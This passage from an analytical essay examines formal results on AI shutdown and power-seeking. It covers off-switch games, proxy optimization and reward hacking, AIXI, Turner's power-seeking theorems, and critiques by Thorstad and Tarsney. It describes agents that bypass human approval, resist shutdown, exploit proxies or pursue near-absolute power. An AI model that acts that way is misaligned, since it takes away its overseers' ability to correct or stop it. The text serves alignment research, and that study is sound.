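Now suppose that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability p. Acting at once yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Waiting yields 0.9(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0.9 − p, so the robot does better by waiting only if p is below 0.1. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 0.98 and waiting yields 0.99 − p, so the threshold is 0.01. In general, waiting is better only if the human errs less often than the robot would by acting without asking.

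For any one of these beliefs, a small p changes the payoffs only slightly, so the perfect human is a good guide to nearly perfect ones. The theorem, however, is that the robot never loses by waiting, whatever it believes. This is true when p is 0 and false for every p above 0, the same pattern as with the ellipsoid. If p is 0.001, for example, a robot that is 99.95% sure does better by not asking. For any belief short of certainty, the robot still loses nothing by waiting if p is low enough, but how low depends on the belief, and no p above 0 is low enough for all of them.

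A weaker universal claim does survive. If the human errs with probability p whatever U is, waiting yields

(1 − p) × E[max(U, 0)] − p × E[max(−U, 0)] = E[max(U, 0)] − p × E|U|.

Since the first term is at least as large as what the robot could get without asking, waiting lowers the robot's expected utility by at most p × E|U|. If U lies between −1 and 1, the loss is at most p. This bound is a Galilean correction of known size to the claim about value. It does not correct the claim about behavior, because a robot that maximizes exactly will bypass the human even for a gain of 0.0005.

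The threshold also depends on which mistakes the human makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled her as a Boltzmann chooser, who errs less often when more is at stake. In the example, a human with β = 2.2 makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If the stakes were +10 and −10, she would make it less than once in a billion times. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the advantage of waiting:

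Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(override).

The slope is how fast the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U. An override is a decision by the human that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain about U (large σ²) and less when its estimate of U is far from zero (large |μ|). The paper's example of a robot that shouldn't wait is an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool.

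Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this reduces the value the robot produces, and that the reduction is larger when the robot has many actions to choose from.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) replaced the normal distribution with any belief, and the Boltzmann rule with error rates that can differ for good and bad actions. The robot does better by acting than by waiting exactly when the expected gains the human would wrongly block exceed the expected losses she would rightly block. If the bad outcome in the 90% example loses 5 instead of 1, acting yields 0.4 and waiting yields 0.9 − 1.4p, so the error rate above which the robot should act rises from 0.1 to about 0.36. The robot should then consult even a fairly unreliable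 human, because she might prevent a large loss.

A robot that is certain of U has no such margin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is optimal for it only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates the human's preferences from her messages. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistant of this kind shuts down when it should, including that the human requests an unneeded shutdown with probability exactly 0. An exact zero like this in a theorem is a reason for an engineer to check whether the conclusion still holds at 0.001.

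Even perfect rationality on both sides isn't enough if each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

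| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan is therefore for the assistant to run code without asking her in half the cases, even though the two share the same goal and neither makes mistakes.

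This failure has nothing to do with optimality, so testing the original theorem only by making the human less rational would miss it. The failure need not occur if the user lacks information only occasionally. Suppose she fails to see the code type with probability q, and the assistant can't tell whether she has seen it. Always asking then yields 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q, which beats 1.75 as long as q is below 0.25. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

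*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the argument's assumptions about the robot. A robot might not value learning, and if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn the human's actual preferences. The first objection concerns the robot's decision rule, because the theorem about free information assumes that agents maximize expected utility. The second has much the same effect as human error, because the robot then learns less about U from the human's decision.

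The opposite conclusion, that agents resist shutdown, can have the same weakness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent pressing, however small the preference. But a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, choosing between preventing pressing and leaving the button alone, prevents pressing 50.25% of the time if preventing is worth 0.01 more, and 99.3% of the time if it is worth 5 more. For any given preference, a large enough β makes prevention reliable, but no finite β does so for every preference. The engineer therefore needs to know the size of the preference as well as its direction before she applies the theorem to her robot.

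### Optimizing an incomplete measure

Developers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they train systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimizing a proxy does harm. In their model, a human's utility increases with each of L attributes of the world, and limited resources force tradeoffs between them. The robot's proxy includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy toward the highest level the resources allow.

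The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

A made-up example with two attributes shows the mechanism. Let x be engagement and y well-being, let true utility be 4x + y, and suppose that well-being can be at most 2 − 1/(1 − x). The robot raises x and leaves y as high as it can:

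| Engagement x (the proxy) | Highest possible well-being y | True utility 4x + y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −8 | −4.4 |
| 0.99 | −98 | −94.04 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when this has to happen. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. If both hold, then for any given level of utility, a robot that reaches the highest possible proxy score ends up at or below that level, whichever attributes the human put in the proxy and whatever algorithm the robot uses. If the first condition fails, the robot could maximize some proxy without this result.

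In the table, no state has an engagement of exactly 1, because well-being would have to be infinitely low. The robot can get arbitrarily close to the best proxy score but can't reach it, so there is no optimal policy. The growing sphere follows the same pattern. If well-being can't fall below −98, the best attainable engagement is 0.99. An optimal policy then exists, and policies close to it have nearly the same true utility, so the limit property and the limit system agree.

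The harm doesn't depend on perfect optimization in either case. Any policy that gets within 0.1 of the upper limit of 1 has a true utility of −4.4 or less. But a weak optimizer that stops at 0.5 doubles the human's utility. A researcher would wrongly conclude that using the proxy always does harm if they looked only at the strongest optimizers, or that it is safe if they looked only at early results.

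Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain the initial improvement. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the shared resource spent on it. In the table, this is 4(1 − x)² for engagement and 1 for well-being. Engagement's sensitivity starts at 4 and falls to 1 at x = 0.5, where true utility peaks. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, raising the proxy also raises true utility in some region around the starting point. This requires an efficient robot, one that sacrifices an attribute outside the proxy only to benefit the proxy. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

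They suggest that the human keep updating the proxy as sensitivities change. For this to work, the robot must change the world slowly enough for her to react, and must not interfere with her updates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risks of a misspecified objective.

Whether a proxy is safe also depends on which policies the robot could adopt. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues called a proxy hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They proved that when the set contains every policy, including those that randomize, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. This is because a policy's expected reward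 is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless the proxy's weights and the true weights point in the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. But for any finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies can't be hacked.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid the problem. If the set includes every policy within some ε > 0 of the maximum, however small ε is, it still allows small changes in frequencies, and the same geometric argument applies. At ε = 0 there may be just one policy left, and the proxy is then unhackable by definition because there is no other policy to switch to. This fits the ellipsoid's pattern, and the limit system is misleading here because the one remaining policy may be terrible by the true measure.

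Experiments with language models have also shown true performance rising and then falling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022. They had one reward model play the part of human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, and then optimized against the proxies. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The true score followed a curve of the form

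score = d × (a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n measures how far the selection moves the system from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d × (a − b ln d).

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 (values chosen for illustration), the score peaks at d = 2, when the system picks the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting value at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers. A developer who generates a few dozen answers is on the rising part of the curve, so she can learn very little from what happens at the proxy's maximum. These results are old, and the constants depend on the models, so an engineer would have to refit the curve for her own system.

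Some problems have hardly any rising part. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or go on to the terminal goal, which the designer wants. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in a common state. A proxy that slightly rewards the instrumental goal lets the agent average M/20 per step by staying there. If a full trip to the terminal goal takes 1,000 steps, the agent averages only M/1,000 per step by making it, one-fiftieth as much.

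This failure doesn't depend on perfect optimality either. The value gap per step is 0.049M, so by the bound from the previous section, an agent with an average regret of 0.005M per step would go for the terminal goal at most about 10% of the time. The conclusion is instead sensitive to a small error in the reward, so the engineer would learn more by checking the rewards her proxy gives for intermediate steps than by checking how well her robot optimizes.

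### AIXI and the world it models

AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is the usual model of an agent with unlimited computing power. No computer program can calculate AIXI's actions exactly, so a world that contains AIXI is not computable and isn't among the environments AIXI considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that AIXI's own actions therefore come from a process outside its class of hypotheses.

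Building up to AIXI in steps shows how this happens. Let agent k predict its surroundings by running every program of k bits for k steps. Agent 20 runs about a million programs for 20 steps each, or about 20 million steps in all. It is an ordinary program, so a computable world can contain it, but no program it considers runs long enough to reproduce what it does. A larger agent can consider such programs, but not ones that reproduce its own behavior. Every agent in the series fits into some computable world, but AIXI, the limit of the series, doesn't fit into any. AIXI is mathematically well defined, so the series has a limit system, unlike the growing sphere. But if the agent has to be part of a computable world, there is no limit system, just as there was none for the sphere.

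Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that this depends on which worlds one allows. An agent has a grain of truth about other agents if it gives positive probability to what they actually do. It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until a certain round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response is a policy of the same kind. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

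Leike and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another. A program can ask whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could also ask this about itself, with p = ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle may give any answer when the probability is exactly p.

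Leike and colleagues use this oracle to construct a class that contains every computable policy and the optimal responses to beliefs about the class. An AIXI-like agent can then be part of the world it models. They also prove that a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, although nobody can tell at any given moment how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because it suggests a way to approximate the agent. They regard that as a better result than any shown for AIXI itself.

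So a limit system does exist if one adds reflective oracles to the world, as Leike and colleagues did, much as a geometer can add points at infinity to ordinary space. Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves itself. This reservation seems right, and it is also a reason not to treat the enlarged world as a description of the engineer's warehouse.

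A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behavior either. Leike and colleagues show that an agent that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs may never learn to act well in an unknown environment. If it believes an action could cause a permanent loss, it avoids the action and never finds out whether the belief was true. They get a better guarantee with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. If all the agents do this, then for every ε above 0 they converge to a situation in which none could gain more than ε by changing its policy. "Optimal" can therefore mean optimal given the agent's beliefs or optimal in its actual environment, and an agent can get closer to the first while remaining far from the second.

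Wyeth and Hutter tried a more direct repair, an agent they call joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions and its observations together, as if the same rules produced both. They tested it on a trivial environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. The failure depends on the agent's probabilities adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment of the kind they study. Wyeth and Hutter also assumed the worst possible sequence of actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

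Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy and plans only one step ahead. Its proponents assumed that its true policy was among those it considered, but did not prove it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) fills this gap in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new variant of them called a reflective universal inductor.

For the engineer, the most important difference between AIXI and her robot concerns the off switch. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons and knows that nothing on the screen can change how they think. AIXI can predict that its rewards will stop after someone presses the switch, but it models the computation that chooses its actions as outside the world, so it can't consider that the switch might end that computation. The engineer's robot runs on a processor that the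 switch turns off, and adding processors won't make it resemble AIXI in this respect. AIXI is a more reasonable guide where the agent's own computation doesn't matter, as in Cohen's argument that an agent would test where its reward comes from.

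## Replacing maximization with other decision rules

The bound from the value gap covers nearly optimal robots, but the engineer's robot might choose by a rule that isn't close to maximization, such as taking any plan that seems good enough. She would like to reach her conclusion without assuming optimality, as Penrose and Hawking reached singularities without assuming perfect symmetry. Turner's theorems on power-seeking are the clearest example of removing the optimality assumption, because he and his coauthors first proved them for optimal policies and he later extended them to many other rules.

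### What "most reward functions" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fix an environment's states and transitions and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so they define "most" through permutations. A permutation shuffles the same rewards among the states, and all the shuffled versions of a reward function form its orbit. Most reward functions favor action a over action b if, in every orbit,

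number of versions that favor a ≥ number of versions that favor b.

Suppose a robot ends up in a place called Off if it complies with a shutdown signal. If it continues, it can go to any of three loading bays and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four places in 24 ways. Off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and a bay has it in the other 18. For each arrangement that makes Off best, swapping Off's reward with a bay's gives an arrangement that makes that bay best. The same count holds for any four different rewards, so continuing is optimal for most reward functions.

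In larger environments, Turner and his coauthors need a similar symmetry. Everything the agent could do after b must match something it could do after a, once one relabels the states. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states that follow a or b. The result holds for every discount factor, but few environments are that symmetric. A second theorem covers more environments, but only for agents that maximize long-run average reward. If such an agent could settle in any of several states, then for any one of those states, it will settle somewhere else under most reward functions. This applies to a spot on the warehouse floor as much as to Off. The robot can visit the spot and leave, but it can't leave Off, so it can avoid settling in Off only by never entering it.

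How much the agent weighs long-run reward matters here. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the next state's reward under each action. If those rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is as likely to prefer Off as to prefer continuing.

Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by the value an optimal agent can get from it, averaged over reward functions and rescaled. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and a junction that leads to all three bays has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

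### Four outcomes and several kinds of mistake

Now let the four rewards be independent and uniform on 0 to 1. Shuffling them doesn't change this distribution, so the share of arrangements in which an optimal robot continues is also the probability that it continues, which is 75%.

The engineer can add Boltzmann choice to this example in two ways. In one, the robot makes a Boltzmann choice among the four outcomes and then goes to the chosen place without error. Averaged over rewards, all four outcomes are equally likely, whatever β is. The robot therefore continues 75% of the time even at β = 0, where it ignores the rewards.

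In the other version, the robot chooses between two actions. It values complying at Off's reward and continuing at the best bay's reward. If D is the second value minus the first, it continues with an average probability of

E[ 1/(1 + exp(−βD)) ].

| β | Chooses among four outcomes | Chooses between two actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | 75% | 69% |
| 20 | 75% | 74% |
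| ∞ | 75% | 75% |

The two columns agree at the optimum but describe different robots everywhere else. Optimality makes no difference to the first column, but it accounts for all of the second column's excess over one half. "Boltzmann choice" therefore doesn't fully describe an imperfect agent, because the engineer also has to know whether her robot errs in deciding where to end up or in choosing its next move.

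The difference can be very large when an agent has to make many choices in a row. Suppose a game has ten steps with two actions at each, one of which ends the game immediately. There are ten ways to lose early, and 1,000 possible final positions for a player who survives all ten steps. A player who picks one of these 1,010 endings at random and steers toward it survives 99% of the time, while a player who picks every action at random survives once in 1,024 games on average.

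### Retargetability in place of optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability. Roughly, a decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

To make this exact, let p(X | θ) be the probability that a rule with setting θ brings about an outcome in the set X. Let A contain the outcome Off and B the three bays. The rule is retargetable n times over from A to B if there are n permutations such that, for every setting in an orbit that makes A more likely than B:

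1. each permutation turns it into a setting that makes B more likely than A,
2. the rule accepts each of these new settings, and
3. different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

The main theorem then follows by counting. Each setting that favors A yields n settings that favor B, and condition 3 ensures that these are all different. So every orbit has at least n times as many settings that favor B as settings that favor A. In the example, swapping Off's reward with each bay's turns the 6 arrangements that favor Off into 18 different ones that favor a bay, so n is 3 for an optimal robot.

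Nothing in the counting step requires the rule to pick the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorem covers several other rules when B contains n copies of A and the available options have the right symmetry:

| Rule | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Minimizing | Picks the worst option |
| Boltzmann choice | Picks better options with higher probability |
| Best of k | Draws k options at random and takes the best |
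| Satisficing | Picks at random among options that reach a threshold |
| Quantilizing | Picks at random from a top fraction of the options |

More generally, the theorem covers any rule that picks among outcomes based only on their expected utilities. Such a rule has no built-in bias toward Off, so if it picks Off under one reward function, it picks a bay under a shuffled version of that function.

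A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose value exceeds a threshold. In the four-outcome example with a threshold of 0.5, at least one outcome qualifies 15 times out of 16, and in those cases the robot continues 75% of the time on average. Replacing maximization with satisficing therefore doesn't make an agent more likely to accept shutdown.

The theorem's "most" is weaker than it sounds, though, because it ignores ties. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the video game character Pac-Man can die at once or survive to eat either of two fruits. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the satisficer's threshold is 3. Of the six possible orders, two make the satisficer more likely to survive than to die, four make survival and death equally likely, and none makes death more likely. The theorem holds even though survival is more likely in only a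 third of the orders.

The theorem also counts settings without considering how strongly each one influences the choice. A robot that makes Boltzmann choices between two actions with β = 0.01 is more likely to continue than comply under 75% of reward functions, just like an optimal robot, but it continues in only about 50.06% of cases. Even a coin toss between the two actions is retargetable by the formal definition, because no reward function makes it favor Off and so there is nothing to redirect. Both of the counts that the theorem compares are then zero.

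A rule that always chooses Off is not retargetable. A robot that copies a human operator who always obeys the signal is not retargetable either, if its reward function has no effect on what it copies.

A symmetry assumption therefore replaces the optimality assumption. The rule must treat outcomes alike except for the values its settings assign to them, a requirement much easier to satisfy than exact maximization. But to predict what a robot will do, the engineer must also assume that its settings are not specially chosen from the minority that favor Off, and that the preference is strong enough to matter.

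Turner and Tadepalli also expect that if a sequence of rules approaches one with this tendency, then under mild conditions the rules will have it too from some point on. They don't prove this, and some condition is necessary because the limit may satisfy the theorem only through a tie. Suppose the t-th rule in a sequence chooses Off with probability 1/2 + 1/(2t), whatever the rewards. Every rule in the sequence favors Off under every reward function, but the limit is a coin toss, which satisfies the theorem. As with Norton's ellipsoid, an engineer who judged the rules in the sequence by their limit would be wrong about all of them.

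### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects items. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. They ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving the room than by staying, because it can visit other rooms, earn other scores and carry other items. Let n be the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Then at least n times as many reward functions in each orbit favor leaving as favor staying. An agent that picks a final screen at random and reaches it will also probably leave.

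What the agent chooses among also affects its first move. The player has five moves, one of which is to climb down the ladder. If the agent chooses by a reward attached to each move, four times as many reward functions favor some other move as favor climbing down. If every other move leads to death, this agent will usually die, while an agent that chooses among later outcomes will usually climb down. Both rules are retargetable, but the first is retargetable toward the other four moves and the second toward the outcomes that climbing down makes reachable.

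A trained agent may be unable to reach the outcomes that a theorist counts. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that adds up fixed points for each item the agent holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the points can't make it leave. Another algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it produces an agent that stays in the first room for the key, keys must be worth more than swords, and swapping the two values sends the agent after the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, should be even easier to redirect.

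These arguments about algorithms are theoretical, but they explain why weak agents may not show a tendency that optimal agents do. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since people can apply a useful method to many tasks. If they are right, the engineer can infer little about a stronger robot from the fact that a weak one doesn't avoid shutdown.

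Limited knowledge can even reverse the tendency. In an example from the earlier paper by Turner and colleagues, going left leads to a choice between two final states, and going right to a choice among three. Two of the three on the right are almost impossible to find, because each requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. With independent uniform rewards, an optimal agent goes right 60% of the time. An agent that has found only the two states on the left and the easy one on the right goes left two-thirds of the time if it maximizes over those three. The engineer should therefore count only the outcomes that her robot knows how to reach.

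### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that counts of this kind can't support predictions about real agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states but can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2019 theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

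Suppose the engineer in the four-outcome example replaces Off with nine Dreamland states, whose rewards are also independent and uniform, without changing what the robot can do in the warehouse. Nine of the twelve final states are now in Dreamland, so an optimal robot enters Dreamland 75% of the time and continues only 25% of the time, which reverses the earlier result.

Thorstad says that defenders of the theorem have two options. They can accept that agents would usually enter Dreamland, which gives engineers an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. But then counting states is not a reliable way to predict behavior, and the same doubt applies to the original count, which treated Off as a single state.

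The second option seems right. If a robot's goal is to deliver parcels, it delivers none in any Dreamland state, so splitting one state into nine shouldn't make it more willing to enter. The theorem remains true because it counts the many shuffled reward functions that value one sheep-counting state far above another, which nobody would expect a parcel robot to have. A defender can reasonably argue that the bays, unlike the Dreamland states, differ in ways that matter to the goals people give robots. But that argument depends on what robots are likely to value, which the permutations don't determine.

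Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers another way to defend part of the conclusion, because one of his definitions of power doesn't involve permutations. He represents a position by the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about from it. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent that maximizes expected utility can never do worse from the more powerful position, whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that survival usually gives more power than death in this sense, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Adding states to Dreamland doesn't affect this reasoning if the robot could also count sheep without entering it.

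The reasoning assumes that staying on and doing nothing is as good for the agent as being off. This isn't true if the agent values shutdown itself. The engineer's robot, for example, gets a reward of 5 for complying with the signal, and it can't get that reward by staying on and standing still.

### Whether permuted goals are live possibilities

Thorstad also objects that permutations of an agent's values don't affect what the agent does. A robot that values Off above every bay will comply, even if 18 of the 24 arrangements of its values would make it continue. The number of these arrangements would matter if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them, but Thorstad thinks this is implausible for a capable agent with reasonable training. Thorstad himself values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and a different upbringing would not easily have reversed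 those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favor crime, but hardly changes the chance that he commits a crime.

Turner and colleagues concede much of this, noting that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They claim only that someone without such information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking under their conditions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that a result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgment.

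A small calculation can help to locate the disagreement. Suppose the robot maximizes its values, and that training is w times as likely to produce each arrangement that puts Off first as each arrangement that doesn't. The robot then continues with probability

18/(18 + 6w) = 3/(3 + w).

With w = 1 this probability is 75%, and training has to raise w to 27 to reduce it to 10%. With 300 bays instead of three, the probability is 300/(300 + w), and w has to reach 2,700. A defender of the theorem can therefore say that the count shows how selective training must be. But Thorstad's example suggests that if training teaches the robot a general habit of complying, w grows along with the number of bays, and adding bays doesn't make compliance harder to achieve.

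This depends on how goals generalize from training, which we can't learn from a count or a story about an old lady. As evidence, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent would act over a long task, and Thorstad's own 2024 paper treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions.

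### What would serve a goal and what an agent pursues

Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue power. Writers often confuse the two. For example, he says money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

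The theorems about optimal policies partly close this gap, because their reward functions represent everything the agent cares about. If the robot dislikes a result that involves harming people, that result has a low reward, and an optimal policy takes this into account. Thorstad's bank robbery is not optimal by his own values. The disagreement then returns to which complete reward functions are likely, and so to the dispute about permutations. Part of the gap remains because an agent may object to an action regardless of its consequences, and a reward that depends only on final states can't express that objection.

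Tarsney acknowledges that agents may have preferences about their own actions. He thinks that, with no information about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it, so agents might still seek power more often than not. But then nobody could be certain that a given agent would seek power, however much was available. His argument also assumes that we know nothing about the agent, which is false of a robot whose designers deliberately trained it to be averse to seeking power.

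Even agents that pursue power may not pursue much of it. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would require agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A robot that delays its shutdown by a minute to finish a delivery counts as avoiding shutdown under the theorem. Turner and colleagues go further in the discussion section of the 2019 paper, where they conjecture that optimal policies for agents with very long horizons tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They call this an extrapolation, and Thorstad is right that they give no extended argument for it. The theorem gives the engineer a reason to test her robot's off switch, but it doesn't show that the robot would try to take over the warehouse.

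### Near-absolute power and large gaps

Tarsney examines how much we can predict about an agent from power alone. His agents maximize expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1 drawn from an unknown random process. The process must not favor any outcome over another, must not rule out any range of utility functions, and must almost never make all outcomes equally good.

He proves that under these assumptions no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that agents are always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one. His example has four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6.

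| Utilities of the four outcomes | Eliminating one | Boosting one | Better position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Eliminating |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Boosting |

An easily satisfied agent wants protection against the worst outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best one. We therefore can't tell which position gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants.

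The difficulty disappears for an agent with absolute power, which can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can be better for it, whatever its utilities. Expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. In Norton's terms, the limit property and the limit system agree. Tarsney concludes that predictions of power-seeking are firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it.

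Tarsney still assumes that agents maximize, but the value gap lets the engineer relax that assumption. Suppose an agent expects a utility of v if it leaves power alone. If it tries for near-absolute power, it gets about 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. Trying is better if s is greater than v, and the gap is s − v. An agent with a regret of ε then leaves power alone with probability at most ε/(s − v). For ε = 0.05:

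| Chance of success s | Utility without trying v | Gap | Highest possible chance of not trying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 100% |

Only the large gap makes the prediction robust to imperfect choice. The four-outcome example behaves similarly. As the number of bays grows without limit, the best bay's reward approaches 1, and a robot that makes Boltzmann choices between the two actions continues 86% of the time at β = 5, up from 69% with three bays. At β = 1, the rate rises only from 56% to 62%. More options have a limited effect because they can't raise the best reward above 1, and a robot with a small β often chooses the worse action even when the difference in reward is large.

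An opportunity for near-absolute power is also likely to be rare, so an agent with low average regret could still decline it every time. To apply Tarsney's result to an imperfect agent, the engineer would need a bound on its regret in the situation where the opportunity arises.

Seeking power needn't mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. He also points out that power's usefulness for many goals may predict little about what agents will do when even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power, as is the case among people today.

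## Replacing the optimal policy with what training produces

Theorists specified every decision rule considered so far, from exact maximization to satisficing, but the rule that the engineer's robot follows was produced by training. Turner and colleagues expected later researchers to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Some have tried to prove what training produces, and others have tested trained systems.

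### What convergence proofs guarantee

The best-known proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. When the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, it updates the entry:

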